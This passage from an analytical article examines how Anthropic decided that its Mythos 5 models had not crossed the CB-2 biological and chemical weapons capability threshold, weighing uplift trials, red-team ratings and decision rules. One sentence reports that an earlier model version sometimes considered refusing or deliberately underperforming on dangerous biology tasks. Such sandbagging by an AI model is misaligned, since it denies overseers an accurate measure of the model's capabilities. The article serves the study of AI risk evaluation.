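| Chemistry trial | Ten PhD chemists worked alone, seven with the model and three with only the internet | Mostly moderate uplift |
| Red teams | Biology and chemistry experts, including a panel from Deloitte, probed the model | Chemists rated its help at or near specialist level; two biologists rated it as equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist |
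| RNA task | The model predicted how well RNA sequences would perform and designed new ones, in eight attempts. 57 people had done the same task | Average above the 75th percentile of people for design and the 90th for prediction |
| Viral-capsid task | The model predicted which of 1,000 altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly | Best median score of all the models tested |

Anthropic considered the tabletop exercise the strongest single sign of CB-2 capability. The graders estimated that without AI, the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days. But six teams is very little data. Generalists took the top two places, which would happen by chance one time in five if all six teams were equally good. This is weak evidence that generalists do better than specialists, though it makes a large advantage for specialists less likely.

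The exercise was stricter than CB-2 in one respect, because the specialists also had Mythos 5. CB-2 concerns whether a team with the model could do what would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist. If generalists with the model can match specialists who also have it, they can presumably match specialists who don't. The exercise was less demanding in other respects, because the teams worked on a defensive problem in plant biology and nobody tested whether their plans would work.

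The scenario trial was closer to the real danger, but Anthropic describes no comparison group working without the model, and the teams themselves supplied the uplift ratings it reports. All five teams also chose the same broad class of weapon, so their plans provide less information than five independent plans would.

The chemistry trial had a comparison group and could have produced a clear result even with ten people. If the model had no effect, all seven chemists with it would outscore all three without it only once in 120 trials. However, Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the comparison group without giving the scores or saying whether "significant" means statistically significant.

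Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied the RNA and viral-capsid tasks from unpublished data, so leaked answers are unlikely to have inflated the results. Anthropic describes both tasks as "necessary but insufficient" early indicators. High scores are therefore only weak evidence that a model has crossed CB-2, though low scores would have been reassuring.

Anthropic ran the tabletop exercise and the two automated tasks on the final model. The red teams and the other two trials used an earlier version, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests. It expected the two versions to be about equally capable but didn't compare them directly. The earlier version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on dangerous biology tasks, although Anthropic thought this too rare to affect its conclusions.

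### What Anthropic counted on each side

Of the evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic put the most weight on the tabletop exercise, the viral-capsid task and the red teams. In one version of the capsid task, Anthropic gave each model training data that could easily mislead it. Earlier models did worse with the data than without it, while Mythos 5 remained accurate, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement. Red-teamers called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

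But Anthropic considered two weaknesses disqualifying. The model was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new. It also had poor strategic judgement. It carried out plans after noticing flaws in them, gave overly optimistic timelines, and missed how errors add up over a long project. Anthropic also couldn't test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

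The company gave less weight to impressive results from short tests for two reasons. In its experience, mostly from software engineering, AI models do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks. It had also found that people need a lot of expertise, both in science and in using language models, to get the best scientific work out of a model. Its exercises often supplied that expertise, which a real team might lack.

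Both reasons are plausible, but the evidence of weakness also came from short exercises. Reviewers found two other faults that Anthropic expected better tools and prompts could reduce: the model invented citations and tended to lose track of constraints in long sessions. A team with months to work could make such improvements, so a 16-hour exercise may understate what the team would achieve. The exercise may also overstate it, because the errors that Anthropic worried about would have more time to build up over months. The shortness of the tests is therefore a good reason for uncertainty, but a weaker reason to lean towards "not crossed".

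The verdict also depended on the wording of the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks companies' policies, an earlier version of CB-2 covered assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists to cross the threshold, a change Anthropic called a clarification. If that summary is accurate, "not crossed" would have been harder to defend under the earlier wording, because Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could materially help expert teams.

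### Why Anthropic added safeguards anyway

Anthropic thought Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It therefore gave Fable 5 new filters that send requests involving advanced biology research to an older, less capable model, and planned to let vetted researchers use Mythos 5 for beneficial work. It judged the remaining risk of a catastrophe from novel weapons to be low but very uncertain, and higher than for any earlier model.

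This is consistent with the earlier formula for when to act, which can justify safeguards even for a model that is probably below the threshold.

The safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Anthropic had designed the filters to catch as much as possible so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. The filters still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic could therefore undo much of the harm from overly broad filters within two months, but it could not undo a successful attack.

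Filters don't protect against theft of the model itself. Anthropic thought a highly capable state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, though it didn't believe such states were making this a priority.

### The five rules side by side

Only two of the five rules produce a definite verdict from the published evidence, and those two verdicts conflict.

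| Rule | Verdict on CB-2 | Most important missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | None | The probability of crossing CB-2 that each signal implies |
| Performance weighting | None; weighting by directness could support either verdict | Past models known to be above or below CB-2 |
| Any-alarm rule | Crossed | Alarm levels for the studies with people |
| Holistic judgement | Not crossed | The results that would have changed the verdict |
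| Causal model | Leans towards "not crossed" | The chance of completing each step with the model, and with a specialist instead |

*Equal weighting* can't be applied directly, because Anthropic published percentiles, rankings and words such as "moderate", which have no common scale to average. Adding up standardised scores, as Dawes did, would probably rank Mythos 5 above its predecessors, but wouldn't show whether it had crossed the capability threshold.

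The assessors for each study could have supplied the missing probabilities. With six signals and the earlier cut-off of 2%, a single probability above 12% would have required safeguards, even if the other five were zero. Since Anthropic placed the model "near the border" of CB-2, at least one assessor would probably have given a probability that high. Equal weighting would then have led to the same safeguards that Anthropic chose. With a cut-off of 50%, the published evidence does not indicate what the result would have been.

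*Performance weighting* requires a record that doesn't exist, since nobody knows of a model that has definitely crossed CB-2. Weighting by directness is possible, but the signals are direct in different ways. The tabletop exercise has the most relevant comparison, because two of its specialists were world-leading experts, and giving it the most weight would favour "crossed". The scenario trial has the most relevant task, but every plan had critical gaps, so giving it the most weight would favour "not crossed". Before seeing the results, a developer would have to decide which kind of directness matters more.

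Under the *any-alarm rule*, the two automated tasks are enough for a verdict of "crossed", because Mythos 5 exceeded the level of "notable" capability that Anthropic had set for each. But these tasks are poor warning signs. Every model Anthropic tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards had beaten the reference score on the viral-capsid task, which came from a simple use of an existing protein model. A rule that counted this result would have flagged much weaker models too.

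Anthropic also had a stricter alarm level for the RNA task, which a model reaches if its average score is above the best human score. One of Mythos 5's eight attempts beat the best human design, but its average did not. If the developer dropped the easy alarms and kept only this one, the automated tasks would no longer support "crossed", and the verdict would depend on the studies with people, for which Anthropic published no alarm levels. A developer who had decided beforehand to count generalists matching specialists as an alarm would still have reached "crossed".

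Anthropic used *holistic judgement*. Its specialists wrote up their findings, colleagues commented on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. This method let Anthropic take account of the model's poor judgement, which has no score. But the company didn't publish what would have led to the opposite verdict, such as a particular tabletop result or a plan without critical gaps. Outsiders can follow its reasons but can't tell how close the decision was.

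A *causal model* would start from what the threshold means. Roughly, a model has crossed CB-2 if

P(success | team with the model) ≥ P(success | team with a specialist)

where both teams are otherwise the same. Each side is a product over the steps from design to deployment. A model can therefore be better than a specialist at several steps and still fall short because it is much worse at one. The gaps in all five plans in the scenario trial suggest that this may be the case for Mythos 5, which is why the causal model leans towards "not crossed".

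The conclusion is tentative because the model's weaknesses may not matter to the team CB-2 describes. That team is well funded and has its own scientists, who might supply the new ideas and catch the bad ones while the model provides specialist knowledge. To find out, Anthropic would need to know how often such a team could fix the gaps in the model's work, and how often a team with a specialist instead of the model would leave similar gaps. The published studies don't include the second kind of team.

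The choice of rule affected the label more than the safeguards. Anthropic's policy calls for CB-2 protections to cover more uses than CB-1 protections, and Fable 5 already had such protections. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that intermediate levels would make borderline decisions like this one easier for outsiders to follow.

### The repeat on Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, which showed modest gains. It repeated the tabletop exercise with the same crop-disease problem, this time with two specialist and three generalist teams. Anthropic reports that the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest score for innovation.

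A developer who relied mostly on this exercise might have concluded that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 and that its more capable successor had not. The reversal is more likely due to small samples. Together, the two exercises suggest that generalists and specialists do about equally well when both have the model. A narrow win for the specialists doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 either, because generalists with the model could lose narrowly to specialists with it and still match specialists without it. Seven of the nine participants who answered said that they could not have completed the task without the model.

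Expert red-teamers rated the model's uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, and a third gave it a 0. The chemists' median is therefore 3 and their mean is 2, so the choice of average changes how capable the model looks. No expert has yet given a model a 4, the rating closest to what CB-2 describes.

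Anthropic added that Mythos 5.1 sometimes misrepresented the findings of published studies and was poor at judging how specific a laboratory plan needed to be. But the company suspected that such weaknesses were worse in the version it gave the red teams than in the one it released. If so, several human-run results were too reassuring for the same reason, which is one of the shared causes of error described earlier. Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence in the verdict.

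### Outside reviews of the 5.1 verdict

The outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 mentioned earlier agreed that the model probably falls below CB-2, but criticised how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied mostly on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons. With so few experts, replacing one could noticeably change the evidence.

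The reviewers also suspected weak capability elicitation in the RNA task. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and a million tokens (the small units of text that models process), which would cost a customer about $50. The reviewers estimated that people received 2 to 10 times as many resources. Anthropic's results partly support this concern. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts. The reports may explain much of the improvement, so a fairer test would increase only the computing budget.

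Their third criticism was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although METR had tested its ability to do AI research. Outside organisations helped with the biological evidence. Frontier Design Group worked on the tabletop exercise and Dyno Therapeutics on the automated tasks, but neither published its own verdict based on all the evidence, including what Anthropic keeps private. The reviewers thought an independent assessment was especially important because Anthropic had admitted to reduced confidence.

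In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mowshowitz also accepts the verdict, but observes that tests for CB-2 have shifted from formal measurements to "what are largely vibe checks". Models keep reaching the top of the formal tests, so Anthropic relies increasingly on people's impressions. Mowshowitz considers this acceptable as long as those involved act responsibly, and thinks Anthropic has largely done so. The same method would offer little protection at a company that was looking for a reason to release its model, so it is a poor basis for regulation.

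These reviewers worked from public evidence, most of which Anthropic had produced and selected. Their agreement is therefore a useful check on the company's reasoning but adds little independent evidence about the model.

### The verdict on Mythos 5.2

Three weeks after Mythos 5.1, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2 as well. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the disqualifying weaknesses. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as the Fable models.

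The company announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again decided the model had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results of a new tabletop exercise, with one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. A team of bacteriophage experts submitted the highest-rated report, and no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In one scenario 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other 14 of 16 said so.

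The graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In June the average estimate for Mythos 5 had been 72.5 days. The tasks had changed since then, so the drop isn't evidence that the newer models are much less useful. A developer can use these estimates to track the danger from one release to the next only if it keeps at least one task the same.

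Scores on automated tests continued to rise. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a 24-hour protein-design test, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing barely relevant studies and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept strong biological safeguards on Fable 5.2. It offered Mythos 5.2 to biomedical researchers who pass its vetting.

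Mowshowitz agrees with this verdict as well, but doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before release. It could also miss a series of small improvements, because a company that mostly compares each model with the previous one could pass the threshold without any single release seeming to cross it. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have triggered CB-2. Anthropic could answer this before its next test, for example by stating what feasibility score from a generalist team would change its verdict.
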